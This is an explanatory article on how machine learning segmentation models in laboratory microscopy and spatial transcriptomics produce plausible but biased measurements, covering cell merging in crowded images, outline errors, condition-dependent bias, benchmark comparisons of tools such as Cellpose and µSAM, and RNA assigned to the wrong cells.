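# Silent errors when machine learning pipelines perform measurement in laboratory science

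## What is a silent measurement error in a laboratory?

A silent measurement error is a wrong result from a measurement process that comes with no crash, warning or implausible value to reveal it. Laboratory scientists turn images and instrument traces into measurements. A biologist photographs cells through a microscope and reports their number or size, and a chemist scatters X-rays off a powder and reports which crystal it contains. For most of the history of these methods, people read the images and traces by eye and by hand. Machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from worked examples, now do much of this reading, and a single model can process thousands of images overnight.

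People misread images too. In *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis*, Othman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the interest in automation to the fact that counts by trained staff vary with experience, fatigue and personal judgment. These mistakes differ between people and between days. A model applies one fixed rule to every image, so a slightly wrong rule can produce errors in the same direction every time.

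The standard international vocabulary of measurement (JCGM, 2012) defines measurement to include counting and exclude properties that have no magnitude. Under this definition, counting cells is measurement but naming a crystal is identification. Laboratories use the same kind of software for both tasks, and both can fail without anyone noticing.

### From a microscope image to a published number

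A laboratory that wants to know whether a drug slows the growth of cultured cells might grow cells in two sets of dishes and add the drug to one set. It then stains the DNA in all the dishes with a fluorescent dye and counts the nuclei, the compartments that hold the DNA, in images of the cells. Most cells have one nucleus, so a count of nuclei serves as a count of cells. The resulting paper might report "30% fewer cells in treated dishes". The steps from the raw images to that percentage form a measurement pipeline. *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents (language models that plan and run an analysis by themselves), divides the pipeline into loading, preprocessing, segmentation or detection, measurement, statistics, visualization and reporting.

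The first step is acquisition, in which a camera on the microscope records light as a grid of pixels, each with a number for its brightness. Models play a small part here, mostly in focusing or choosing which parts of the dish to photograph, which an operator at the eyepiece used to do. The settings strongly affect every later step. In *A biologist’s guide to planning and performing quantitative bioimaging experiments*, Senft, Diaz-Rohrer and colleagues (2023) warn that overexposure makes an image useless for measuring brightness, and that lenses can make the center of an image brighter than its edges.

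Preprocessing cleans up the image. *From cells to pixels* (Fazeli, Haase and colleagues, 2025) lists noise removal, filtering and registration (aligning images with one another) among the usual operations. A trained model can replace a fixed noise filter, but it may add detail the camera never recorded. Senft and colleagues allow almost any processing that is reproducible and makes the outlines more accurate, but they advise measuring brightness on the original image, or on one corrected only for uneven light and background.

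The next step is segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to which object, and it is the step that trained models have changed the most. Older methods start from an intensity threshold, counting every pixel brighter than some cutoff as nucleus and the rest as background. *Introduction to the Quantitative Analysis of Two-Dimensional Fluorescence Microscopy Images*, a 2009 tutorial, describes the classic sequence, in which the analyst evens out the illumination, finds nuclei by threshold and then uses each nucleus as a seed to find the edge of its cell. Othman and colleagues note that such methods often perform poorly on overlapping cells and uneven staining.

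Two widely used tools work differently. Cellpose, first trained on more than 70,000 outlined objects, predicts a direction from each pixel toward the middle of its cell and groups pixels whose directions lead to the same place. *Cell Detection with Star-convex Polygons* (Schmidt, Weigert and colleagues, 2018) introduced StarDist, which predicts the distance from a pixel to the edge of its nucleus in 32 directions and joins the endpoints into a rounded polygon.

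Each tool learned what to outline from the examples in its training set rather than from a biologist's written definition of a cell. Othman and colleagues stress that performance depends on how closely new images resemble those examples. According to the Cellpose documentation page *Models*, the current Cellpose models were trained on objects 7.5 to 120 pixels in diameter, with a mean of 30. A laboratory with larger cells may need to adjust a setting.

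After segmentation, measuring is mostly arithmetic, which replaces the hand counter and the ruler. The count is the number of outlined objects, and the area of a nucleus is its number of pixels times the area of one pixel. This can still go wrong. If someone enters a pixel width that is 5% too large, every area comes out about 10% too large, because the width is squared to get the pixel's area.

The last steps are the statistics and the figure, usually produced with conventional software. The program averages the counts, compares treated with untreated dishes and draws error bars. These bars show how much the counts vary, but not whether the outlines were right. The figure shows perhaps one image from each group beside a chart that summarizes thousands, so a reader sees very few of the outlines behind the chart.

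### Wrong outlines, and how anyone knows they are wrong

Segmentation software can fail in four basic ways. It can miss a nucleus, outline something that is not a nucleus, outline one nucleus as several objects (a split error), or outline several nuclei as one (a merge error). *nucleAIzer*, a paper on a nucleus-segmentation tool of the same name, counts these errors, which requires some arbitrary choices. For example, it counts a split into two pieces only if each piece covers at least 30% of the real nucleus.

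Many methods easily merge neighboring cells because they first label each pixel as cell or background and then treat every connected patch of cell pixels as one object. Schmidt and colleagues explain that where nuclei are crowded, a few mislabeled pixels are enough to join two neighbors. The count is then one too low, even though almost every pixel is labeled correctly.

To call an outline wrong, an analyst needs something to compare it with. That is the reference annotation, a set of labels, usually drawn by people, against which developers train or test a model. Many papers call it ground truth. A common way to make the comparison is the Dice score, one of the overlap measures that Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, catalog:

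Dice = 2 × (pixels in both outlines) / (pixels in the first outline + pixels in the second)

The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If a nucleus covers 400 pixels in the reference, and the model's outline covers 360 of those and nothing else, the Dice score is 720/760, or about 0.95. Most people would consider that excellent, but the measured area is 10% too small. An outline 10% too large could also score about 0.95, so the score doesn't show whether the model's outlines tend to be too small or too large.

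A related measure, intersection over union, divides the area shared by two outlines by their combined area. Schmidt and colleagues used it to decide when a predicted nucleus matched a real one, then calculated a score by dividing the number of matches by the sum of matches, misses and false detections. On real fluorescence images, StarDist scored 0.86 when a match required an overlap above 0.5, but only 0.12 when it required more than 0.9. Newer models do better, but the gap between these scores shows that a tool can be quite good at finding nuclei and much too imprecise for measuring their size.

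The reference annotation can also be wrong. In *Three-dimensional cellular dynamics and mandibular morphogenesis*, a study of the developing jaw, two experts outlined the same test images and agreed with each other at a Dice score of 0.83, while a version of Cellpose agreed with the manual outlines at 0.86. These scores suggest that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but they don't measure whether either the model's or the experts' outlines are correct.

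Annotators can also disagree consistently in one direction. *Bioimage analysis for multiplexed FUCCI acquisitions powered by deep learning*, a study that uses fluorescent markers of the cell cycle, compared AI-assisted labels with manual ones. Between 80% and 90% of nuclei matched at an overlap of at least 0.5. One annotator consistently marked more nuclei than the other, including faint ones that had to be inferred from nucleus-shaped gaps in a different stain. A model trained on the stricter annotator's labels would probably learn to omit faint nuclei, and a test against that same annotator's labels would score these omissions as correct.

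### Why more data do not help

Measurement error has two components, random and systematic. JCGM defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and notes that its expected value is generally taken to be zero, meaning that overshoots and undershoots balance in the long run. Systematic error, or bias, is the part that JCGM says "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". It shifts repeated measurements in the same direction, so repetition does not remove it.

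Suppose the average image holds 100 nuclei, the model misses one nucleus in ten, and its counts vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 20, partly because of real variation across the dish. The random error of an average over *n* images is 20/√*n*, so it shrinks as more images are added, but the average undercount stays at 10 nuclei per image.

| Images averaged | Random error of the average | Expected average and its 95% interval | Undercount |
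|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 90 (78 to 102) | 10 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 90 (86 to 94) | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 90 (89 to 91) | 10 |

In this example, taking more images narrows the interval around the wrong value, which makes that value look more certain. With ten images, the interval is still wide enough to include the true value of 100. It typically starts to exclude the true value at around 16 images, a modest number for an automated microscope, and with a thousand images the true value lies far outside it.

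Combining the bias of 10 nuclei with the random error of 20 nuclei per image gives a typical total error of √(10² + 20²/*n*) for an average over *n* images. The total is about 22 nuclei for one image, 10.2 for a hundred and 10.02 for a thousand. Averaging more than a hundred images barely reduces the error because nearly all of what remains is bias, which a laboratory can reduce only by identifying and correcting it.

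A laboratory that knows about the undercount can divide by 0.9 to recover the right average. A constant undercount also cancels out in some comparisons. A fall from 90 cells to 63 is 30%, the same as a fall from 100 to 70. The error does not cancel if the model misses a larger share of nuclei in treated dishes than in untreated ones, which makes the error condition-dependent, or if the study reports an absolute count. JCGM's definition also includes systematic errors whose size and causes are unknown, which a laboratory cannot correct this way.

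### What makes an error silent

Most software failures are easy to notice because they give the analyst a reason to check the result. A program crashes, or stops because a file is missing. Some failures produce an impossible number, such as a negative area or a count of zero in a dish full of cells. Others produce a plausible number but a plainly wrong outline, such as one that extends across empty background.

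An average count of 90 nuclei gives a laboratory no reason to suspect an error when the true average is 100. In many experiments, neither would an average of 60, because the laboratory is counting the cells to find out how many there are. A silent error can therefore be large, as long as the result falls within the range that people would believe.

Better models can make errors harder to notice. Schmidt and colleagues present it as a strength of StarDist that, when it makes a mistake, it either omits a nucleus or draws a plausible shape, whereas the methods they compared it with sometimes produced shapes with holes or ridges. This is an improvement for most purposes, but someone scrolling through results is more likely to notice a ridged outline than a missing one.

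Senft and colleagues recommend laying the outlines over the original images to judge their accuracy. This catches many merged and missed nuclei, but a thousand images with a hundred nuclei each produce 100,000 outlines, so in practice people check only a few. Small shifts of the boundary are even harder to catch. The 400-pixel nucleus that was measured as 360 pixels is about 23 pixels across, and its outline has moved inward by slightly more than half a pixel all the way round. Few people would notice that on a screen, though it reduces every area in the study by a tenth.

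Software updates can also cause silent errors. When Cellpose's developers released new models in June 2026, they reported that the updated version of an existing model predicts fewer spurious masks (outlines with no real object behind them) in low-contrast regions. This is an improvement, but a laboratory that upgraded halfway through a project could get lower counts from its fainter images afterward, with nothing in the results table to mark the change.

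Whether an error is silent therefore depends on which checks someone runs. A careful hand count of twenty images would reveal the 10% undercount.

### Fabrication and generated figures are different problems

A silent measurement error involves no dishonesty. In image fabrication, by contrast, a person duplicates, splices or retouches a picture to support a claim. According to Senft and colleagues, authors may adjust brightness and contrast to show an observation faithfully, but edits that remove detail or rescale intensity nonlinearly generally count as misleading. AI-generated figures raise a different concern, because a generative model can produce convincing images of cells that no microscope photographed.

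In both of those cases the picture is false or altered, and an examiner can search it for traces such as repeated patches or mismatched backgrounds. With a silent pipeline error the picture is genuine, the authors believe their number, and the code runs as they intended, so an examiner would find no manipulation. Rerunning the code on the same images would normally return the same wrong value. Recounting the original images would expose the error, but outsiders can do this only if they can get the images, and Senft and colleagues observe that papers often offer image data only "upon request".

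## How can a model miscount or misoutline cells and still give a plausible number?

A cell count is a total, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose an image contains 100 nuclei, and a model merges eight pairs of neighbors and splits five other nuclei in two. It has outlined 21 nuclei wrongly, but its count of 97 is only 3% off. Errors in average size also partly cancel, because merged nuclei raise the average and split ones lower it.

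The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the images. If the cells become more crowded or the stain gets dimmer, one kind can start to outweigh the other, and experimental treatments often change crowding and brightness.

### Merging in crowded fields

Merging gets worse as cells get closer together. *Improved Quantification of Cell Density in the Arterial Wall* (van der Laan, Reesink and colleagues, 2022) measured this in three-dimensional images of mouse arteries. The software used a filter and a threshold rather than a trained model, and treated each connected patch of bright pixels as one nucleus. Two people counted the nuclei in 12 scans by hand and found 130 per scan on average, while the software found 93.

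The undercount averaged 27% and grew by about 2 percentage points for every 10 extra nuclei in a scan. On that trend, the software would report about 79 nuclei in a scan of 100 and about 111 in a scan of 170, so a true difference of 70% would look like 40%. When the team added a step that splits merged nuclei, the undercount fell to an average of 1.4% and no longer depended significantly on crowding.

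*A Novel Dictionary Based Computer Vision Method* (2013) compared several tools on images in which about 30%, 60% and 75% of nuclei touched a neighbor. The established tools became significantly less accurate as that share rose. Some common scores would not show this decline because they are based only on whether each pixel is cell or background. *Extracting Fluorescent Reporter Time Courses of Cell Lineages from High-Throughput Microscopy* (2011) points out that such scores do not penalize a failure to separate touching cells.

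Trained models also miscount crowded cells. Mohammed, Fonder and colleagues (2025), in *CellFMCount*, tested 13 counting methods on 275 images of stained nuclei from rat and mouse progenitor cells. Their own model had the lowest average error overall, but it was still off by an average of 9 cells in images with up to 250 cells, 21 in images with 251 to 500, and 82 in images with more than 500. It came within 5% of the hand count in only about half of the images.

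The team also tested a counting method built on Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose model for outlining objects in photographs, without training it on their images. Its average error was 45 cells in the sparsest group and 1,026 in the densest. These averages don't distinguish overcounts from undercounts, so they don't show how much of the error is bias. But in the paper's example of a very dense image, all three models shown counted too few cells.

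Crowding can also reduce false detections. *New software for automated cilia detection in cells (ACDC)* (2019) reports how well a program for detecting cilia, the small hairs on cells, found nuclei. False detections amounted to 4.5% in sparse cultures, with about 10 nuclei per image, but there were none in crowded cultures, with about 40. A laboratory using this program to compare the two would overcount nuclei slightly in the sparse cultures only.

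### Size limits and brightness thresholds

Many pipelines discard objects that seem too small or too large to be a cell. This removes dirt and obvious mistakes, but it can also worsen the undercount when two cells are outlined as one, because discarding the merged object lowers the count by two instead of one. An earlier version of van der Laan and colleagues' method rejected 6.5% of detected objects as too large. A size limit also can't catch every merger, because two small nuclei together may be no larger than one big nucleus.

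Nuclei differ in how much DNA they contain and how tightly it is packed, so some take up more stain than others. According to *Limits of Applicability of the Voronoi Tessellation*, a 2016 paper on the arrangement of cells in tissue, a single brightness cutoff makes dark nuclei look too small and bright nuclei too large. A drug that only made nuclei brighter would therefore appear to enlarge them. The paper's remedy is to give each nucleus its own cutoff, at 60% of its average brightness.

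A threshold can also bias a measurement in the same direction every time. *A Novel Validation Algorithm Allows for Automated Cell Tracking* (2011) estimated how much of a culture dish was covered by stem cells. The detector found the cell bodies but cut off their fine extensions, so the covered area always came out too low.

Trained models have thresholds too, although users may never see them. *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* (Archit and Pape, 2026) describes the ones in µSAM, a version of SAM adapted to microscopy. µSAM predicts whether each pixel belongs to a cell and how far it is from the cell's center and edge. The software applies thresholds to these predictions to get starting regions, ideally one per cell, and then grows the outlines from them. A strict threshold can leave two starting regions in one cell, which splits it. If the threshold is loose, the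 starting regions of two neighboring cells can join, and the cells are merged.

Archit and Pape changed only this last stage. Their version allows several starting points per cell, draws an outline from each and discards the duplicates. They used the same match-based score as Schmidt and colleagues, averaged over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. On one set of microbe images, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.70 with the same trained model. Readers therefore can't judge how accurate an analysis was from the model's name alone.

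### Images unlike the training data

A 2026 benchmark, *Microscopy Cell Segmentation*, trained StarDist on fluorescent nuclei, bacteria and mouse immune cells. StarDist scored 0.56 on new images of the immune cells but only 0.05 on pancreatic cancer cells filmed in a flow chamber. Cellpose-SAM, which combines Cellpose's method with the part of SAM that interprets images, scored 0.77 on the cancer cells after training on the same data. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to StarDist, because the benchmark left out the rotated and altered copies of training images that StarDist usually relies on. The flow-chamber test also used only 57 images.

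A change of stain can make a counting model fail. Mohammed and colleagues trained their model on images of a stain that marks all nuclei. On images with other stains, its average error rose from 22 cells to 606. Images with those stains average about 27 cells in their dataset, so the model must have been counting hundreds of cells that weren't there. Anyone who looked at a few of the images would notice. A smaller error is more dangerous, because a count of 35 instead of 27 would look plausible.

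Microscopy images vary widely between laboratories. *Microscopy Matching* (Hui, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used images from 200 experiments in about 135 laboratories. Cellpose 3, µSAM and two other segmentation tools often failed badly on these images, while the team's own tool did not. The team did not test Cellpose-SAM, so the results may understate how well the best current tools perform.

Some cells are inherently hard to outline. In *Impact of image segmentation on high-content screening data quality for SK-BR-3 cells*, Hill, LaPan and colleagues (2007) found that poor outlines were frequent in a breast cancer cell line used in drug research. They trained a second program to pick out the well-outlined cells, and it was right 81% of the time.

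### Three-dimensional tissue seen in two dimensions

Most images of tissue don't capture its depth. *Characterization of epithelial cells, connective tissue cells and immune cells*, a 2020 pilot study of the human airway, used slices 5 µm thick. Nuclei that lay above one another could look like one large nucleus, and the blade had cut through others, leaving only a piece. The study excluded anything smaller than 40 µm² to remove false objects, but this also removed small pieces of real nuclei. According to the paper, cells with large nuclei may be overrepresented as a result.

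The count from a slice also depends on the size of the nuclei. Suppose the nuclei are spheres 8 µm across and the software counts every piece of a nucleus in the image. A 5 µm slice then contains part of every nucleus whose center lies inside it or within 4 µm of either face, a band 13 µm deep. If a treatment swells the nuclei to 10 µm, the band becomes 15 µm deep and the count rises by about 15%, even though the tissue contains no more cells. Perfect outlines would not prevent this, because every piece counted is part of a nucleus.

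### A boundary one pixel off

Take a round cell with a radius of 10 pixels, which a model outlines with a radius of 11. The true outline lies entirely inside the model's, so the factors of π cancel and the Dice score is

Dice = 2 × 10² / (10² + 11²) = 200/221 ≈ 0.90

If a model outlines a round cell with a diameter 10% too large, the measured area is 11²/10² = 1.21 times the true area, or 21% too large. If the laboratory estimates volume by treating the cell as a sphere, the result is 11³/10³ ≈ 1.33 times the true volume, or about 33% too large.

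The same outline error, measured in pixels, causes a larger percentage error in area for a smaller cell. For a cell with a radius of 5 pixels, an outline 1 pixel too far out all the way around makes the area 44% too large. A laboratory that photographs its cells at lower magnification, to fit more of them in each image, therefore gets a larger bias from the same 1-pixel error.

A shifted boundary also changes what the software measures inside the cell, because the outline includes some of a neighboring cell's signal. In methods that record RNA, the software can then assign molecules to the wrong cell. *The Challenge of Cell Segmentation in Spatially Resolved Transcriptomics* (2026) warns that the resulting patterns are reproducible and easy to mistake for biology.

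### How current general-purpose models perform

Developers have tried to avoid many of these problems by training models on large, varied collections of images, and by some measures they have succeeded. *Synthetic data enables human-grade microtubule analysis with foundation models for segmentation* cites a report by Cellpose-SAM's developers that, on standard tests, the model's output matches annotators' labels more closely than different annotators' labels match each other.

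Archit and Pape tested several such models on 36 datasets. Cellpose-SAM was among the top three for all four types of image, with average scores from 0.36 for fluorescent cells to 0.54 for unstained cells. These scores look low partly because the measure includes very strict overlap requirements. Some failures also don't show in the averages. On images of bone marrow cells from myeloma patients, Cellpose-SAM scored 0.18, while µSAM, with the improved last stage, scored 0.55. Archit and Pape helped develop µSAM, but Cellpose-SAM had the higher average on three of the four image types in their tests.

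A model can score better in its developers' tests than in tests by others. The paper that introduced *CellSAM*, another adaptation of SAM, reported that the model beat general-purpose Cellpose models in almost every comparison. In Archit and Pape's tests, CellSAM beat Cellpose 3 on two of the four image types and lost on the other two.

Overlap scores don't show how segmentation errors affect the numbers a biologist would report. *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data* (Miao, Surguladze and colleagues, 2026) looked at both the scores and those numbers. It compared four models, Cellpose-SAM, µSAM, CellSAM and cyto3 (an older Cellpose model), on images of cultured human lung cancer cells, using outlines drawn by experts as the reference.

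In images of living, unstained cells, Cellpose-SAM and CellSAM found about as many cells as the experts did. But CellSAM's outlines were much too small on average, because many of them covered only part of a cell. A laboratory that checked only the count would have missed this error. µSAM and cyto3 drew more accurate outlines but missed many cells. Cellpose-SAM did best, though it still missed several cells. Further training on six expert-labeled images helped it find some of these, but with only three images left for testing, the improvement was not statistically significant.

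The models did better on fluorescence images, in which one stain marked the nucleus and another marked the rest of the cell. All three SAM-based models performed about as well as human experts, even when the images were dim or had a bright background. In these poorer images, cyto3 usually found the cells but outlined little more than their nuclei. If a treatment weakened the stain, cells measured with cyto3 could therefore appear to have shrunk.

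Miao and colleagues then ran six models on eight images of human intestine, made with a method that stains the same tissue for more than 40 proteins. They sorted cells into groups by the protein levels inside each outline, and called a group mixed if no single cell type made up more than 90% of it.

| Model | Cells found | Average area (pixels) | Share in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellpose cyto3 | 194,384 | 396 | 19% |
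| Mesmer | 207,884 | 525 | 41% |
| Cellpose-SAM | 228,002 | 371 | 31% |
| CellSAM | 240,912 | 390 | 20% |
| InstanSeg | 244,754 | 331 | 24% |
| µSAM | 245,350 | 365 | 26% |

µSAM found 26% more cells than cyto3 in the same images. Part of the difference is that cyto3 missed many cells in muscle and connective tissue, while µSAM sometimes outlined noise. Mesmer's average area was 59% larger than InstanSeg's. For round cells, that would be a difference in radius of less than 3 pixels, or about 1 µm. Any of these totals could appear in a paper without raising suspicion. The team had no hand-drawn outlines for the tissue, so the table shows how much the models disagree but not which is closest to the truth.

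The choice of model also changed which cell types appeared. Only Mesmer's outlines produced a separate group for the interstitial cells of Cajal, rare cells that help control movements of the gut. Only CellSAM's and InstanSeg's produced one for dendritic cells, a type of immune cell. None of the six models' outlines produced a separate group for natural killer cells, although experts had identified some in the same tissue. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could easily conclude that a missing cell type was absent from the intestine.

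No model was best at everything. Mesmer had the largest share of cells in mixed groups, but after further sorting in one region, its proportions of cell types were the closest to the experts'. This agreement is limited evidence of Mesmer's accuracy because the experts had worked from outlines drawn by an older program, Cytokit. Cytokit's outlines were the largest of all and Mesmer's were the next largest, so some of the agreement might come from a shared tendency to draw cells too big.

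### When the error differs between groups

In a comparison of two groups, the damage from a condition-dependent error depends on how far apart the detection rates are. For counts with few false detections:

measured ratio = true ratio × (share detected in treated dishes / share detected in untreated dishes)

Suppose treated and untreated dishes both have 150 cells per field, but the treatment makes cells clump together. The model detects 90% of the untreated cells and 70% of the treated ones, so it reports 135 and 105. The measured ratio of treated to untreated cells is 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, which looks like a 22% loss of cells when there was no loss. This apparent loss might make biological sense, since a drug that makes cells clump could also kill some of them.

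The same mechanism can hide part of a real effect. Suppose a growth factor doubles the number of cells from 100 to 200 per field. If the model finds 95 of the 100 but, because of crowding, only 150 of the 200, the measured increase is 58% instead of 100%.

In the artery study, six of the 12 mice carried a gene that let the researchers kill muscle cells in the artery wall, and the other six were controls. After merged nuclei were split, the density of nuclei was 34% lower in the mice that had lost cells than in the controls. Without splitting, the software would have missed more nuclei in the crowded control arteries and so understated the loss. If the scans in both groups covered similar volumes of tissue, the trend line implies that the measured loss would have been only about 23%.

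Whether an error cancels depends on its form and on the comparison. The first four rows of the table below use counts per field, and the last two use areas in pixels.

| Error | True values, untreated and treated | Measured values | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses 10% in both groups | 100, 50 | 90, 45 | −50% | −50% |
| Model adds 10 false cells to every field | 100, 50 | 110, 60 | −50% | −45% |
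| Treatment causes clumping | 150, 150 | 135, 105 | 0% | −22% |
| Crowding hides new cells | 100, 200 | 95, 150 | +100% | +58% |
| Outlines are 1 pixel too wide in both groups, and radius falls from 10 to 8 | 314, 201 | 380, 254 | −36% | −33% |
| Outlines are 1 pixel too wide in treated cells only | 314, 314 | 314, 380 | 0% | +21% |

The constant 10% undercount cancels in the percentage change, but it shrinks the absolute difference from 50 cells to 45. An error that adds the same number to every count, as in the second row, leaves the difference at 50 cells but makes the percentage change wrong. A boundary shift of one pixel in both groups cancels only partly, because it adds proportionally more to small cells than to large ones. The clumping error and the one-sided boundary shift don't cancel in either kind of comparison, and they create a difference where none exists.

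### Why rare cell types are easy to overcount

Many studies also report what fraction of cells belongs to some type, such as dividing cells or one kind of immune cell. Two rates describe how well a model recognizes that type. Sensitivity is the share of cells of that type that the model labels correctly, and specificity is the share of other cells that it correctly leaves out. If *p* is the true fraction:

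measured fraction = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity)

When a model measures what fraction of cells belong to a type, its count includes both the cells it correctly recognizes and the ones it wrongly includes. Suppose the true fraction is 1%, and the model's sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 98%. Among 10,000 cells, 100 belong to the type and the model finds 95 of them. It also wrongly includes 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 cells. The measured fraction is 293 in 10,000, or 2.9%. That is about three times the true fraction, and about two-thirds of the cells it counted don't belong to the type.

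This model labels about 98% of all cells correctly, and 2.9% is a believable figure for a rare cell type. The same error rates have little effect on the estimate for a common type. If half of the cells belonged to that type, the model's estimate would be 48.5%.

Misclassification also distorts comparisons between groups, even if both error rates stay the same. If the rare type doubles from 1% to 2% of cells, the measured fraction rises from 2.9% to 3.9%, an increase of about a third. The absolute difference is much closer to the true value, at 0.93 percentage points instead of 1. A laboratory that knows both error rates for its own images can solve the formula for *p*, but the rates have to hold in each group. If the true fraction stays at 1% and the treatment lowers specificity from 98% to 97%, the measured fraction also rises from 2.9% to 3.9%, about the same increase as if the rare cells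 had doubled.

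## How do misdrawn cell boundaries distort gene-expression results?

If a model misdraws a cell's outline, it can assign molecules to the wrong cell. This happens in spatial transcriptomics, a family of methods that record the identity and location of RNA molecules in a tissue, and it is one of the best-documented silent errors in laboratory science.

Cells copy the genes they are using into RNA, so a cell's RNA shows what type of cell it is and what it is doing. Single-cell RNA sequencing, an older method, breaks a tissue into loose cells or nuclei and reads the RNA of each one, so the analyst no longer knows which cells were neighbors. Spatial methods keep the tissue in one piece, so a researcher can ask whether immune cells inside a tumor behave differently from those outside it. Misdrawn cell outlines distort the answers to this kind of question the most.

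### How software credits RNA to a cell

Commercial instruments for this work include Xenium from 10x Genomics, MERSCOPE from Vizgen and CosMx from Bruker. Each detects RNA from a fixed panel of several hundred to several thousand genes in a thin slice of tissue. Fluorescent probes attach to the RNA, and a microscope photographs the slice repeatedly. The pattern of light at each spot identifies the gene. The raw result is a list of points, each with a gene name and a position but no record of which cell the molecule came from.

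That information comes from segmentation. The instrument also photographs a DNA stain, and sometimes stains for the cell's membrane or interior, and software uses these images to outline the cells. According to *The Challenge of Cell Segmentation in Spatially Resolved Transcriptomics*, CosMx and MERSCOPE use versions of Cellpose for this. Without a membrane stain, the usual method is to find each nucleus and expand its outline by a fixed distance. The software then assigns every molecule inside an outline to that cell, producing a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

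Transcript misassignment means crediting an RNA molecule to the wrong cell. An incorrect cell outline can cause it, but it can also happen when the outline is perfect. RNA can drift a little from where it started, and cells in a slice can lie partly on top of one another, so a molecule from the upper cell appears inside the outline of the lower one.

Misdrawn boundaries distort results most for cells that contain much less RNA than their neighbors. A tumor cell may hold ten times as much RNA as the immune cell next to it. Suppose the instrument detects 40 molecules from a T cell, a type of immune cell, and 400 from each of the four tumor cells around it. If 2% of each tumor cell's molecules fall inside the T cell's outline, they add 32 foreign molecules, and 44% of the RNA assigned to the T cell comes from the tumor. If the T cell loses 2% of its own RNA to its neighbors, they gain less than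 one molecule in total.

NanoString (2023), the company that developed CosMx, ranked segmentation error as the most important source of inaccuracy in such data, far ahead of false or missed detections of RNA. This ranking favored the company's product, since CosMx had better segmentation than Xenium but was less sensitive in a comparison on tissue from one patient. Researchers without a stake in CosMx have since reached similar conclusions about how much misassignment matters.

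### Why the error looks like biology

*The impact of segmentation error on differential expression analyses* (Danaher, 2024), by a Bruker statistician, describes a comparison of T cells inside a tumor with T cells in the supporting tissue around it. Misdrawn boundaries assign RNA for keratins, structural proteins that many tumor cells make in large amounts, to the T cells inside the tumor. They also assign RNA for collagens from the supporting tissue to the T cells outside. As a result, T cells falsely appear to make more keratin when they enter a tumor. Danaher reports that spurious findings like this are often the most significant ones in the analysis.

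Differential expression analysis, the standard tool for such comparisons, looks for genes whose average RNA count differs between two groups of cells. For one gene in T cells, the model should be

expected count = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (1 if the cell is in the tumor, otherwise 0) + misassigned molecules

The analyst wants *b*₁, the real effect of being in the tumor. If the model leaves out the last term, its estimate becomes

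estimated *b*₁ = true *b*₁ + (average misassigned molecules inside the tumor − average outside)

Keratin RNA comes from tumor cells, so misdrawn boundaries assign more of it to T cells inside the tumor than to T cells elsewhere. This is a condition-dependent error because it varies with the cell's location, which is what the analyst is studying. It therefore doesn't cancel, as it would if T cells everywhere were assigned the same number of foreign molecules.

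Suppose T cells make no keratin RNA, but misdrawn boundaries assign them an average of one keratin molecule per 20 cells inside the tumor and one per 100 outside. With 100 T cells in each group, the analyst would typically find five molecules inside the tumor and one outside, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each group, the totals would be about 500 and 100. A standard test would practically rule out chance, and the analyst would wrongly report that T cells express five times as much keratin inside the tumor as outside.

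*Cell Simulation as Cell Segmentation*, the paper that introduced the segmentation program ProSeg, argues that random noise would be tolerable in spatial transcriptomics but that assigning transcripts to the wrong cells is a more serious problem. Misassignment makes a cell's apparent gene expression depend on whatever lies next to it, and the relation between the two is the main thing people use spatial transcriptomics to study.

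An expert would recognize some of these false findings. In a guide to the Bruker software package *smiDE*, McGuire (2025) shows RNA from the keratin gene *KRT17* inside the outline of a macrophage, an immune cell that should not make it. A biologist who saw *KRT17* at the top of a list of macrophage genes would probably suspect a mistake. A false result is harder to spot for a gene that tumor cells express at high levels and macrophages express at low levels, because an increase in macrophages would be believable.

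### What re-analysis of real data found

Mitchel, Gao and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed existing data in *Impact and correction of segmentation errors in spatial transcriptomics* to find out how common the problem is. Their published code, kharchenkolab's *cellAdmix-Notebooks*, covers six datasets: four from human cancers (breast, lung, ovarian and pancreatic) and two from mice (hypothalamus and small intestine). The datasets come from more than one kind of instrument, so a single machine can't be the cause.

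*Impact of Segmentation Errors in Analysis of Spatial Transcriptomics Data* concludes that segmentation errors currently confound most analyses of cell state, meaning what a cell is doing as opposed to what type it is. The paper's 2025 preprint describes molecules assigned to the wrong cells as "often dominating the set of top hits". Researchers usually pick genes for follow-up experiments from these top hits, so these errors are the most likely to waste their time and money.

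The affected analyses included differential expression, tests of whether a cell's gene activity depends on which cells are next to it, and ligand–receptor analysis. Misassignment alone can produce an apparent dependence on neighboring cells, because the extra RNA comes from them. Ligand–receptor analysis looks for one cell type that makes a signaling molecule and another that makes its receptor, and infers that the first may be signaling to the second. If a tumor cell makes both, and some of its RNA for the signaling molecule falls inside a T cell's outline, the analysis can report a nonexistent signal from the T cell to the tumor.

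*Differential Expression Analysis for Spatially Correlated Data* (Vasconcelos, McGuire and colleagues, 2024) found that false discoveries can greatly outnumber true ones, both because of segmentation errors and because neighboring cells tend to resemble each other. A thousand cells in one clump carry less information than a thousand scattered across many tissues, but standard tests treat the two as equal and so overstate how certain a difference is.

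In an example from colon cancer, McGuire describes a search for genes that B cells express more in the middle of dense clusters of immune cells. The ordinary analysis found 141 genes. After corrections for segmentation error and the resemblance between neighboring cells, nine remained. The other 132 cannot all be attributed to misassignment, because the correction for resemblance removed some of them, and a stricter test can also discard real effects.

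The most detailed evidence comes from Bilous, Buszta and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving sensitivity, specificity and signal contamination in Xenium spatial transcriptomics*. They produced new Xenium data from 41 sections of breast and lung tumors from 27 patients. They estimated how much of each cell's RNA came from a second cell type, and found that this share was higher when that type was more common nearby, both in their own samples and in public Xenium data from other tissues. They take this as evidence that RNA spills sideways between cells. The pattern doesn't fully rule out vertical overlap between cells, since a cell lying on top of another is probably of the same type as the cells around it.

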